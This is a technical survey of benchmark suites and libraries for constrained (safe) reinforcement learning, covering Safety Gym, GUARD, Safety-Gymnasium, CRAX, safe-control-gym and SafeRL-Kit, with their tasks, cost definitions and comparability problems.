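# Benchmarks and toolkits for comparing safe reinforcement learning algorithms

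## What constrained reinforcement learning is and why it needed common tests

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some measured harm, such as collisions, low. Researchers compare safe reinforcement learning algorithms using shared simulated tasks and open-source code, a practice that took shape around the release of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019).

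### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each step, an agent observes the current state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In most of the work discussed here, the policy is a neural network that turns an observation into probabilities over actions. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end point, after which the environment resets. The return is the sum of rewards over one episode, and training adjusts the policy to raise the average return.

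*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents environments small enough to show all of this at once. The agent moves left, right, up or down on a grid of at most ten by ten cells. In several of the environments, it loses one point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal cell, and an episode ends at the goal or after 100 steps. Reaching the goal in ten steps therefore gives a return of 40, while taking thirty steps gives 20. The agent isn't told the route, so it starts with more or less random moves and learns to repeat the ones that led to more reward.

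An on-policy algorithm learns only from data that the current policy has gathered, while an off-policy algorithm also learns from stored older data. This difference can change an agent's behaviour. In one of the gridworlds, an agent on its way to a gold coin worth 50 points can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points, after which nine in ten of its moves are random. Leike and colleagues ran the same agent, Rainbow, with an off-policy and an on-policy update rule. The off-policy version drank the whisky because its estimates assumed that it would follow the best route afterwards. The on-policy version learned from what happened after it drank, and walked round the flask.

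### Adding a cost and a limit

Trial and error can also be dangerous. OpenAI observed that an untrained robot arm in a factory might flail at random and hit someone working nearby. This is harmless in a simulator, but the same learning process could do damage on a real machine. The problem of learning without such accidents is called safe exploration.

The usual formal treatment is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), whose theory Eitan Altman set out in 1999. It is a decision problem with a reward to maximise and one or more costs whose expected total must stay under a limit. The cost is a signal of its own, separate from reward, that records unsafe events at each step. With a single cost the problem reads:

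$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d$$

Here π is the policy, τ is an episode it produces, r and c are the reward and cost at step t, 𝔼 is the average over many episodes, and d is the cost limit. Many theoretical papers multiply later rewards and costs by powers of a discount factor slightly below 1, so that earlier ones count more. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei that introduced Safety Gym, evaluates agents using the undiscounted version above.

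For example, a robot might have to roll from goal to goal across an arena with hazardous circles on the floor. It earns reward for progress towards goals and incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends inside a circle. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and d is 25, the robot may spend an average of up to 25 steps per episode in hazards. Because the limit applies to the average, a cost of 50 in one episode and 0 in another would satisfy it. Other kinds of constraint exist for stricter safety requirements.

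In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) traced how the constraint changes such a robot's path. A policy trained for reward alone cut straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals in the episode. A policy trained with a constraint went round most of them and still reached 31. The loss of reward was small in this case, but a useful test needs some loss. If the fastest route were already safe, an algorithm that ignored the constraint would pass. A limit that a reward-only policy would break is called binding.

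Under this formula, once the expected cost is under d, lowering it further has no benefit. Ray and colleagues consider this appropriate for a safety requirement, since systems generally reach a point past which they do not become usefully safer. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) recounts Altman's result that the best policy may also have to act partly at random. For example, if a shortcut incurs a cost of 40 per episode, the detour incurs none and the limit is 25, then always taking the shortcut breaks the limit and never taking it gives up reward. Taking it in five episodes out of eight brings the average cost to exactly 25.

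If a problem is small and its rules are fully known, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. This method is impractical for a robot with dozens of continuous sensor readings, so researchers have to use approximate algorithms, which they can evaluate only by experiment.

### The patchwork before 2019

Those experiments had little in common. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced the CPO algorithm in *Constrained Policy Optimization* and tested it on two tasks of their own. In Circle, an agent earns reward for running in a wide circle but must stay inside a narrower safe region. In Gather, it collects green apples and avoids red bombs. They judged the results by comparing curves of return and cost over the course of training. In most of these plots, the cost also included a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state.

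Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built a different pair of environments. In one, a ball must follow a target without leaving a box; in the other, a spaceship must reach a target without touching the walls. They required the constraint to hold in every state, ended the episode at any violation, and scored methods by total violations during training. They said that methods such as CPO, which keep average cost under a limit, were unsuitable for this purpose.

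Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) used different tests again in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*. On a grid they called Mars Rover, where the shorter path runs past more rocks, they limited the probability of a crash. On six simulated robots, they limited the average motor torque to 25%. They did not compare their method with CPO or the method of Dalal and colleagues, judging them unsuitable because they handle other kinds of constraint. Readers therefore could not use these three prominent papers, published over two years, to rank the methods against one another.

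Another weakness of home-made tests was that nobody else had checked them. On Walker2d, one of the six robots, a policy trained with no penalty used 24.6% torque, which already met the 25% limit, and earned a reward of about 3,364. The new constrained method ended at 25.2% torque and a reward of about 592, so it lost most of the reward with no gain in safety. On three of the six robots, it finished slightly above the limit, at up to 26.7%, which Tessler and colleagues accepted as close enough. That may be reasonable, but another team could have chosen a different tolerance.

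When researchers did reuse a task, they tended to change it. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019), for example, used a smaller version of the Mars Rover grid. The paper's new algorithm looks for any policy that satisfies a set of constraints, including a minimum reward, while the algorithm it was compared with maximises reward. The two were therefore solving related but different problems on the same grid.

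AI Safety Gridworlds was the closest thing to a common test. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) presented its nine environments in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*. They cover a broad range of safety problems, including agents that resist interruption and agents that exploit errors in their reward. Only one environment, island navigation, concerns safe exploration. In it, a robot that is not waterproof must cross an island to reach a goal, and it should never enter the water, even while learning. At each step, the robot receives its distance from the nearest water as side information.

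Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents on it, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. Neither algorithm could use the side information. The team ran 20 seeds (repetitions with different random choices) and discarded the worst quarter because A2C tended to be unstable. Discarding those runs is tolerable in a study of whether agents can solve a puzzle, but not in a comparison of safety, where the worst runs matter most.

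Island navigation was also too easy in one respect. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) notes that an agent can memorise a sequence of moves without learning to judge states, because the environment is deterministic and the goal is close. Researchers still use the gridworlds; *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, uses them with agents built on language models. But Leike and colleagues named three-dimensional worlds with physics as a next step, and Safety Gym later provided such worlds for comparing constrained algorithms.

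### The case for keeping cost out of the reward

When Ray and colleagues released the new environments, they also argued for posing the problem with constraints. They pointed out that safety engineers make a system safe by keeping it away from hazards, which a constraint expresses directly. They found two faults with the alternative, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward so that the agent maximises r − wc for some fixed weight w.

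The first is that no general rule converts a desired level of safety into the right weight. Suppose a shortcut through a hazard brings extra reward Δr and extra cost Δc. The penalised agent gains by taking it whenever Δr is greater than wΔc, so the weight needed to deter it depends on the ratio Δr/Δc. That ratio varies with the robot, the layout and the agent's skill, and the designer does not know it before training. If the weight is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

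Earlier experiments bear this out. When Achiam and colleagues trained a four-legged robot on Circle with a penalty weight of 1, it collected reward and ran up massive costs. With a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. Tessler and colleagues applied one weight, 0.1, to all six of their robots:

| Robot | Torque without penalty | Torque with weight 0.1 | Reward without penalty | Reward with weight 0.1 |
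|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% | 32.8% | 94.4 | 16.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8% | 13.9% | 2,989.5 | −0.4 |
| Ant | 36.7% | 16.6% | 1,313.1 | 1,012.2 |

The same number left Swimmer over the 25% limit, made HalfCheetah useless and worked fairly well for Ant. More recent results are similar. Tomilin and colleagues found that an agent that simply subtracts cost from reward stayed under the limit on 88% of their easiest tasks but only 25% of their hardest.

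A penalty can still express the right behaviour. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that, under certain mathematical conditions, there is a weight at which the penalised problem and the constrained one share a solution. That weight is hard to find. OpenAI illustrated the difficulty with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the fine is fixed, reckless driving may be profitable when the car earns enough per trip. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

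The second fault is that even a weight that produces a safe agent in the end does not control how the agent behaves during training. Dalal and colleagues observed that an agent has to violate a constraint many times before a penalty has any effect on it. They tried penalties at six distances from the boundary on each of four tasks. With every setting, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation, and the best distance varied from task to task with no visible pattern.

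Ray and colleagues held that constraints resolve both faults. Their argument about the first is persuasive, but their claim about the second is too strong, because a limit on expected cost does not by itself restrain an agent that is still learning. Achiam and colleagues had already noted that methods which adjust the penalty during training guarantee a safe policy only once they converge. Ray and colleagues similarly conceded that algorithms that keep no store of past experience must keep having unsafe events to learn from them. To measure the problem, they counted all the cost an agent incurs during training as well as the cost of the finished policy.

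A more basic objection is that someone still has to write the cost function, so constraints only move the difficulty from one function to another. Designers misspecify rewards, and agents exploit the errors. Designers can just as easily forget to assign a cost to something dangerous. Ray and colleagues responded to this objection that methods for learning a reward from human data, such as people's choices between two behaviours, can also learn a cost. They also conjectured that costs would transfer between tasks better than rewards do. For example, a cost for striking a human applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little help with another.

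The reply shows that constraints and learned objectives are compatible, but not that learned costs are accurate or transfer. Ray and colleagues left both questions for later research. Their benchmark environments come with hand-written costs. A good score there is evidence that an algorithm keeps the given cost within its limit, but it doesn't measure whether somebody chose the right cost.

The formulation nevertheless became popular. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the CMDP as the prevalent formalism in the field, and Tomilin and colleagues call a bound on expected cumulative cost the most widely used form of constraint.

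### What a suite and a library each hold fixed

Researchers have built two kinds of shared software for this formulation. A suite is a set of environments used as a common test. It fixes the robots, the tasks, the reward and cost at each step, and how starting layouts vary, so that two teams who report a cost of 25 on the same task have counted the same events. A library is a collection of algorithm implementations with shared training code. It fixes how an algorithm such as CPO is implemented, including details that a paper's formulas leave open. OpenAI published its environments as Safety Gym and its algorithms separately as Safety Starter Agents, whereas CRAX offers eight tasks and seven reimplemented safe algorithms together.

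Whoever runs the comparison still has to make some decisions. Safety Gym, for instance, supplies a cost at every step but no cost limit. Ray and colleagues chose a limit of 25 for their own experiments.

Ray and colleagues' first results show why both benchmarks and toolkits matter. In 2017, CPO had stayed within its cost limits better than a method that adjusts the penalty on cost during training, but the order reversed on Safety Gym. Averaged over 18 environments, on a scale where an algorithm that ignores cost scores 1, CPO exceeded the limit by 0.593 and the best of the adjustable-penalty methods exceeded it by 0.018. Ray and colleagues inferred that the new environments were harder than those on which CPO had done well. However, they had also left out the learned estimate of future danger used with CPO in most of the 2017 experiments, and had tuned each class of algorithm by hand. Because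 both the tasks and the implementation changed, the reversal alone doesn't show which was responsible. Finding out would require running both versions of CPO on the same suite.

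## Navigation and locomotion suites from Safety Gym to CRAX

In Safety Gym, a simulated robot earns reward for reaching a location and incurs cost for what it hits or drives over on the way. Later suites have mostly kept this design but changed the robots, the tasks and the underlying software, and each change affects which results researchers can compare.

### Safety Gym

Safety Gym uses MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies, and comes with three robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with one control for driving forwards or backwards and another for turning. Car has two independently driven wheels and a free-rolling one at the back, so an agent must coordinate the two driven wheels even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so an agent must learn to walk before it can navigate. Every control takes a value between −1 and 1.

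There are also three tasks. In Goal, the robot drives to a marked circle, which then moves to a new random place. In Button, it must press the highlighted button among several. In Push, it has to move a box into a goal circle. The benchmark versions give a bonus for each success and a small "dense" reward for progress towards it, since an agent given only the bonus might wander for a long time before receiving any reward.

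Five kinds of element can add cost. Hazards are circles on the floor, vases are light blocks that the robot shouldn't touch or move, pillars are rigid obstacles, and gremlins are objects that move around quickly. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button also adds cost. These elements call for different skills because a pillar physically stops a careless robot, while the robot can drive through a hazard without slowing down.

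| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hazards, plus one vase that carries no cost | More hazards, and vases that do carry a cost |
| Button | Hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons | More hazards and gremlins, and wrong buttons |
| Push | Hazards, plus one pillar that carries no cost | More hazards, and pillars that do carry a cost |

Combining the robots, tasks and difficulty levels gives 27 environments. Nine are at level 0, which has no unsafe elements, so researchers can use them to check whether an algorithm can learn the task at all. The other 18 have constraints. In the experiments of Ray and colleagues, each step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, however many things the robot touches at once, and every other step has a cost of 0.

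Safety Gym moves all the objects to new random positions at the start of each episode. Ray and colleagues did this because earlier benchmarks, such as Atari games, required little or no generalisation. The positions vary continuously, so a layout practically never repeats and an agent can't succeed by memorising a route, as it could in the island navigation gridworld.

This tests generalisation only in a limited sense, because training and evaluation layouts come from the same distribution. The suite has no separate test set, although users can create one with its environment-building tool. A good score therefore means the agent can handle new arrangements of familiar objects at a familiar density. Ray and colleagues suggested studying a larger change by training an agent at level 1 and then moving it to level 2.

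### One step of PointGoal1

PointGoal1 is the Goal task at level 1 with the Point robot. In an example with invented distances and rewards, the robot is 2 metres from the goal and a hazard lies directly between them.

The agent first receives an observation, part of which describes the robot's own motion. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a successor suite, lists twelve numbers in this part for its version of Point, three each from an accelerometer, a velocity sensor, a gyroscope and a magnetometer. The rest of the observation describes the surroundings through simulated lidar, a sensor that measures distances in many directions. By default, Safety Gym divides the directions around the robot into bins, loops over the nearby objects and fills each bin with a value that depends on how close an object is. Each lidar detects only one kind of object. In this example,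 the goal lidar and the hazard lidar both register something straight ahead, and the hazard is closer.

The policy then outputs two numbers, say 0.9 for driving forwards and 0.1 for turning. The simulator applies them and moves the robot to 1.98 metres from the goal, just inside the edge of the hazard. The agent earns a reward of 0.02 for the progress and incurs a cost of 1 for being in the hazard. Steering to one side would have earned a smaller reward on this step but incurred no cost.

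The environment returns the reward as usual and reports costs separately in the `info` dictionary, with a figure for each kind of unsafe element and an overall figure. An algorithm that ignores these costs trains for reward alone, so researchers can run constrained and unconstrained algorithms on the same task.

Bumping into the vase incurs a cost in PointGoal2 but not in PointGoal1. When the robot enters the goal circle, it receives the bonus and the goal moves, but the hazards stay where they are. After 1,000 steps, the episode ends and Safety Gym samples a new layout.

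### Bullet-Safety-Gym and GUARD

MuJoCo required a paid licence until late 2021. Sven Gronauer's Bullet-Safety-Gym (2022) avoided this by using Bullet, a free physics engine, for its 16 environments. Bullet and MuJoCo calculate motion and collisions differently, so scores from Bullet-Safety-Gym cannot be compared with those from Safety Gym. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes Bullet-Safety-Gym's robots as realistic but too limited in variety, and notes that it has only navigation tasks.

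The GUARD suite extends Safety Gym's code to more robots, tasks and constraints. It adds walking and hopping robots, two robot arms and a drone, some of which have to reach goals or avoid hazards in three dimensions. Its Push task replaces the box with a ball, which is harder to control because it can roll away. In the Chase task, the robot follows targets that retreat from it, and in Defense it prevents targets from entering a protected circle.

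GUARD's most distinctive constraint is the "ghost", a hazard that moves towards the robot. A ghost's speed is proportional to its distance from the robot, so it slows down as it approaches, and it stops within a set radius. If it strays too far from the centre of the arena, it heads back. Users can adjust these speeds and distances to make ghosts more or less aggressive. When Zhao and colleagues replaced eight static hazards with eight ghosts, the cost of a reward-only agent rose for every robot they tried. Both use the same cost rule, so the ghosts' movement made the task harder.

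The GUARD paper is inconsistent about the benchmark's size. It lists 11 robots and 7 tasks in the introduction, 8 robots in a later section, and 72 test environments in an appendix, based on 9 robots, 4 tasks and 2 types of constraint. The appendix count is the one to cite, since 9 × 4 × 2 is 72 and the ninth robot is presumably Point, which appears in the experiments. Zhao and colleagues also criticize Safety Gym for having no high-dimensional robots. This is hard to reconcile with Safety Gym's Doggo, which has twelve controls, more than any robot in GUARD. GUARD's real additions to Safety Gym are movement in three dimensions and hazards that pursue the robot.

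### Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym's most pressing problem is its outdated software. It controls MuJoCo through the mujoco-py package, which has not been updated or supported since 2021 and needs particular versions of the GCC compiler. Ji and colleagues also found that an outdated version of NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, caused errors. Researchers may therefore have to rebuild an old computing environment before they can rerun a Safety Gym experiment.

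Safety-Gymnasium, from a group at Peking University, connects to MuJoCo directly and uses Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Gym interface. It installs with a single command and renders images on a CPU twice as fast as Safety Gym. It keeps Safety Gym's three robots and adds a steerable racing car and a four-legged Ant. Ji and colleagues tested these five robots on four navigation tasks (Goal, Button, Push and Circle) at two levels, for a total of 40 environments.

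Circle comes from the 2017 CPO experiments, and Safety Gym included it only for debugging. In Safety-Gymnasium, the reward and cost at position (x, y) with velocity v are:

$$R=\frac{v^{\top}[-y,\,x]}{1+\big|\,\lVert[x,y]\rVert_2-\rho\,\big|}\qquad C=\mathbf{1}\big[\,|x|>x_{\lim}\,\big]$$

The numerator grows as the robot moves faster around the centre, and the denominator reduces the reward as the robot strays from a circle of radius ρ. The cost is 1 whenever the robot is beyond the left or right boundary. These boundaries cut through the circle, so the robot has to leave the most rewarding path to stay safe.

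The suite's speed-limit tasks are simpler still. A walking, running or swimming robot earns reward for moving forwards and incurs a cost of 1 on every step that its speed exceeds a threshold, so reward and cost conflict directly. Ji and colleagues found that an Ant trained for reward alone had an episodic cost of about 944, meaning it was speeding on almost every step. The tasks have no obstacles, so there is no layout to randomise.

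Other additions go beyond one robot with simple sensors. In the vision tasks, the agent sees camera images, with or without depth, of construction sites and racetracks instead of Safety Gym's plain geometric shapes. In the multi-agent tasks, several agents control parts of one body. For example, two agents might each move two of Ant's legs, or four agents might each move one. The agents share a reward, but each has its own cost limits. In another set of tasks, two robot hands throw and catch a ball while the forefinger must stay within a restricted range of motion. This set runs on a graphics processor, unlike the navigation and speed-limit tasks.

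Ji and colleagues identified faults in Safety Gym that could affect older results. One of its two lidar options, which is not the default, cannot detect low-lying objects. They also object to costs of only 0 or 1, because touching a vase gently then counts the same as hitting it hard. Their own speed-limit and Circle tasks still use 0 or 1, so they are objecting more to how Safety Gym handles collisions than to binary costs in general.

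Safety-Gymnasium also adjusted the physical models of Point and Car to stop them from oscillating too much, a less visible change that matters more for comparisons. PointGoal1 is therefore not quite the same test in Safety-Gymnasium as in Safety Gym. If a researcher compares a baseline score from a Safety Gym paper with a new run in Safety-Gymnasium, the robot differs as well as the algorithm.

### CRAX

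Training usually simulates the robot on the central processor (CPU) and updates the neural network on the graphics processor (GPU), which often has to wait for data. CRAX, released in June 2026, avoids this delay by running both steps on the GPU. It uses JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code for GPUs, and MJX, a version of MuJoCo built on JAX. The standard configuration runs 2,048 copies of the environment in parallel.

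Tomilin and colleagues took Goal, Push, Circle and Velocity from Safety-Gymnasium and added four new tasks. Several of the tasks accept more than one of the suite's eight robots, but the main experiments use one robot for each:

| Task (robot) | What adds cost | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (Point) | Entering or hitting hazards | 12 hazards | 20 hazards, 8 of them solid |
| Push (Point) | Entering or hitting hazards | Goal stays still | Goal moves |
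| Circle (Point) | Leaving the boundary or entering hazards | Wider boundary, no hazards | Narrower boundary, 2 hazards |
| Velocity (Humanoid) | Exceeding a speed limit | 1.41 m/s | 0.71 m/s |
| Height (Humanoid) | Rising above a height limit | 1.30 m | 1.00 m |
| Lift (six-legged Spider) | Putting restricted feet on the floor | 2 restricted feet | 4 restricted feet |
| Pathway (two-legged Walker2d) | Stepping in hazards or falling | Gaps of up to 6 m between hazards | Gaps of up to 2 m |
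| Reach (two-link arm) | Moving any part of the arm over a hazard | 4 hazards | 10 hazards |

#### How much faster it is

Tomilin and colleagues timed CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium on the same machine, using the Goal task and two Velocity tasks. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with a few copies of the environment, but it levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, depending on the task, and ran out of memory beyond 256 copies. CRAX kept speeding up with thousands of copies, reaching about 340,000 steps per second with Humanoid and about a million on the other two tasks. Its peak speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium.

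The full CRAX evaluation took two weeks on one H100 GPU. The CRAX paper estimates that an equivalent evaluation on Safety-Gymnasium, which was not run, would take close to a year. The estimate is plausible and may be low. Eight algorithms on eight tasks at three levels, with ten seeds each, make 1,920 runs. At 500 million steps per run, that is about 960 billion steps, which would take roughly a year and a half at 20,000 steps per second.

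The benefit for a single experiment can be smaller, because CRAX trains for many more steps. Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps, while CRAX's budget is 500 million. At Safety-Gymnasium's peak speeds, simulating 10 million steps takes between 8 and 56 minutes. A 500-million-step PPO run on CRAX's Reach task took 13 minutes, so the time per run can be similar. Off-policy training on the same task took longer, at 41 minutes.

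However, older code often runs far below its simulator's peak speed. Zhao and colleagues needed about seven hours for 6 million steps on GUARD's simpler robots, or roughly 240 steps per second. CRAX would be much faster than a set-up like that.

#### Why its scores are not comparable

CRAX makes the inherited tasks harder instead of copying them exactly, because its faster simulator allows much longer training. Goal and Push have denser hazards of varied shapes and sizes inside a walled arena. CRAX's Point robot is also a ball that can move in any direction, while Safety Gym's has to turn first.

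CRAX also changes how cost is calculated. In PointGoal1, each step inside a hazard incurs a cost of 1, wherever in the hazard the robot is. In CRAX's Goal task, the cost of a cylindrical hazard rises from zero at the edge to a maximum at the centre. If that maximum is 1, a robot halfway between the edge and the centre incurs 0.5 per step, so under a cost limit of 25 it could spend 50 steps there, twice as many as in Safety Gym. Tomilin and colleagues state that scores on these tasks are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium results.

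The Ant robot's speed-limit task is the exception, because it needs only a standard robot and a threshold, which is 2.62 m/s in both suites. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with an adjustable penalty on cost, in both suites for 2 million steps with ten seeds. To align the returns, they switched off CRAX's reward scaling and set the episode length to 1,000 steps. In both suites, the return settled near 3,000 and the cost oscillated around the limit of 25. However, PPO-Lagrangian reached that return after about 1 million steps in CRAX and about 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. The cause of this gap is unclear because the two versions of PPO and the two physics engines differ in several ways. The result supports comparing final scores across the suites on this task, but not learning speed.

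#### Learning from pixels

By default, CRAX's agents receive numerical readings, as in Safety Gym, but they can also learn from 64 by 64 pixel images taken by a camera on the robot or one watching it from outside. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and three constrained algorithms from each view at level 1. On five of the eight tasks, none of the algorithms learned a meaningful policy. On Goal, Push and Circle, every algorithm earned less from the robot's own camera than from numerical readings, and even less from the outside view. None of them learned to push the block from the outside view. The cost limit was also harder to meet.

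The five failures provide little evidence about safe learning from pixels, which Tomilin and colleagues present as an open challenge. Reward-only PPO failed on those tasks too, so the difficulty was in controlling the robot from images at all. Part of the reason may be that the agents received one still frame at a time, which doesn't show how fast a limb is moving. For now, only the three navigation tasks can be used to measure how well a method handles cost from pixels.

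#### Other limits

MJX doesn't yet support some types of rigid-body collision that the CPU version of MuJoCo handles, which restricts the scenes that CRAX can simulate. The published evaluation covers only limits on expected total cost and includes no tasks with several agents or algorithms that learn a model of the environment. A method written for another framework would need rewriting in JAX to keep the whole training loop on the GPU.

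### Choosing between them

If the results have to be compared with earlier papers, Safety-Gymnasium is the natural choice, since Tomilin and colleagues describe it as the most widely used benchmark for safe control of simulated robots. Rerunning the older algorithms is still safer than copying their scores. The original Safety Gym is now worth installing mainly to reproduce a result obtained with it.

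If the researcher will run every algorithm anew, comparability with old scores matters much less and CRAX has the advantage, provided a suitable GPU is available. The time CRAX saves can go into more seeds and more careful tuning, which both make a ranking more reliable. For small computing budgets, Ray and colleagues recommend six of Safety Gym's environments: PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1, CarGoal1 and DoggoGoal1. These cover every robot, every task and both constrained levels, and Safety-Gymnasium has environments with the same names.

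Difficulty needs checking task by task, because a task that is too easy or too hard cannot separate algorithms. At CRAX's level 1, reward-only PPO already stays under the limit of 25 on Height and Pathway. The limit becomes binding at level 2 for Height and level 3 for Pathway. On Lift at level 3, every method that met the limit earned almost no reward. In Safety Gym, the constrained algorithms had similar difficulty getting the Doggo robot to walk safely. A short run with a reward-only agent will show whether a task is too easy, and checking whether any safe policy earns a worthwhile return will show whether it is too hard.

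Randomised layouts are desirable for testing whether an agent has learned to avoid obstacles in general. Safety Gym's navigation tasks have them, and GUARD inherits the mechanism. CRAX places the hazards in Pathway and the targets in Reach at random, but the paper describes the hazards in Goal only as scattered around the arena. A user who needs a new layout in every episode would need to confirm in the code that CRAX generates one.

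Randomness also makes results noisier, since some layouts are more crowded than others. Ji and colleagues saw pronounced swings in performance on navigation tasks. On Walker2d's speed-limit task, algorithms that met the limit earned anywhere from 27% to 51% of the reward-only agent's return, so Ji and colleagues overstated when they called the differences in reward between algorithms on speed-limit tasks negligible. Speed-limit tasks are still a sensible place to check that an implementation works, but a claim about avoiding obstacles needs navigation tasks, with enough evaluation episodes to average over easy and difficult layouts. Tomilin and colleagues used 128 episodes for each final policy.

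## Suites for robot control, driving, vision, industrial planning and fixed datasets

A point robot among hazards can show whether an agent gives up reward to avoid harm, but some practical questions need other tests. An engineer who already knows a machine's equations of motion will want to know whether learning adds anything. A car must avoid almost all collisions, and a robot guided by a camera must recognise a danger before it can avoid it. Factory schedules combine yes-or-no decisions with decisions about quantities. An agent may have to learn from recordings alone when trial and error is too dangerous.

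### Learned policies and control theory

Control engineers usually design a controller from a machine's equations of motion. Safety Gym doesn't provide these equations, so it can't test such controllers on equal terms with learned policies. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, built a suite for both. It simulates a cart that balances a pole, a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) that moves only up and down, and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Each machine must either hold a set position or follow a path. The equations for the planar quadrotor are:

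$$\ddot{x}=\frac{(T_1+T_2)\sin\theta}{m}\qquad \ddot{z}=\frac{(T_1+T_2)\cos\theta}{m}-g\qquad \ddot{\theta}=\frac{(T_2-T_1)\,\ell}{I}$$

x and z are the horizontal and vertical positions, θ is the tilt, T₁ and T₂ are the thrusts of the two pairs of propellers, m is the mass, g is gravity, ℓ is the lever arm and I is the resistance to rotation. Unequal thrusts tilt the drone, and the tilt turns part of the thrust sideways. The suite supplies these equations in symbolic form, so a control method can differentiate them or use them to predict the drone's motion over the next few seconds. PPO does not use them and learns only from states and rewards.

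Users can constrain the state (e.g. a maximum height) or the input (e.g. a maximum thrust). These constraints must hold at every step, so a drone that leaves the permitted area for ten steps has failed, even though an episodic cost limit of 25 would allow those ten steps.

The suite can also disturb the machine in repeatable ways. A user can randomise the starting state, the drone's mass or the pole's length, add noise or jolts to the commands or the measured state, and apply outside forces such as wind. These disturbances test whether a controller still works when the equations it was given are slightly wrong.

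Yuan and colleagues used this set-up to compare PPO and SAC, a standard off-policy algorithm, with GP-MPC. At every step, GP-MPC uses the equations to plan a short sequence of inputs that respects the constraints, applies the first input and then plans again. It also learns from data how far the equations are off, and keeps a wider margin from the constraints where its estimate of this error is less certain. Although Yuan and colleagues gave GP-MPC a model that overestimated the parameters by 150%, PPO and SAC needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to match the accuracy GP-MPC had before any training. With training, GP-MPC reached its best performance using a tenth of the data PPO and SAC used, or less.

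Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the prior model. The comparison therefore measures the value of a rough model and doesn't show that GP-MPC would learn faster than PPO without one. The gap in safety was smaller. On the cart-pole, PPO with Dalal and colleagues' safety layer, which corrects actions, eventually satisfied the constraint about as well as GP-MPC but needed far more data, while plain PPO did not reach that level.

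In the disturbance tests, RAP, which trains a policy against an adversary that disturbs its commands, handled noisy commands well but a changed pole length less well. A researcher who tests such a policy only on the disturbance used in training would overestimate its robustness.

These machines are simple, with at most six numbers describing their state. In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) reviewed methods that combine learning with mathematical safety certificates from control theory, and found that systems with many variables or incomplete observations are the main obstacle to scaling them. The strong results of model-based control in safe-control-gym may therefore not extend to a walking robot or one guided by a camera.

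### Driving with a target of zero

MetaDrive is a lightweight driving simulator released in 2021. The agent controls a car's speed and steering, observes the car's own state, the route and lidar readings of its surroundings, and earns reward for reaching markers along the road. In *SafeRL-Kit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used MetaDrive to compare constrained algorithms. They doubled the traffic density and set a cost of 1 for every step in which the car collides with something or is off the road. In SpeedLimit, a simpler task based on another group's 2020 paper, a car earns reward for driving forwards and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it exceeds 1.5 metres per second.

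SafeRL-Kit is a library of five off-policy methods that share the same training code. Safety Layer corrects each risky action. Recovery RL hands control to a second, cautious policy when the predicted risk is too high. The Lagrangian method puts one adjustable price on cost, while Feasible Actor-Critic learns a separate price for each state. Exact Penalty Optimization, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in the same paper, charges a fixed price on predicted cost above a threshold. The results are averages over five seeds:

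| Method | Episodic cost, SpeedLimit | Episodic cost, MetaDrive | Success rate, MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Layer | 76.3 | 12.9 | 73% |
| Recovery RL | 187.1 | 14.2 | 78% |
| Lagrangian | 7.3 | 9.2 | 74% |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 7.8 | 3.3 | 68% |
| Exact Penalty Optimization | 5.4 | 4.3 | 73% |

No method achieved the aim of zero cost at every step. On MetaDrive, all five would have met the limit of 25 common in navigation benchmarks, although a car that spends 14 steps of a drive colliding or off the road is unsafe. The methods differed much more in cost than in success rate. Feasible Actor-Critic had the lowest cost on MetaDrive, but its 95% confidence interval overlapped with that of Exact Penalty Optimization, so these results don't establish which is safer.

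Zhang and colleagues put violations by Safety Layer and Recovery RL on SpeedLimit at around 10%, but the costs they report imply higher rates. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so costs of 76 and 187 mean the car was speeding for at least 15% and 37% of the time.

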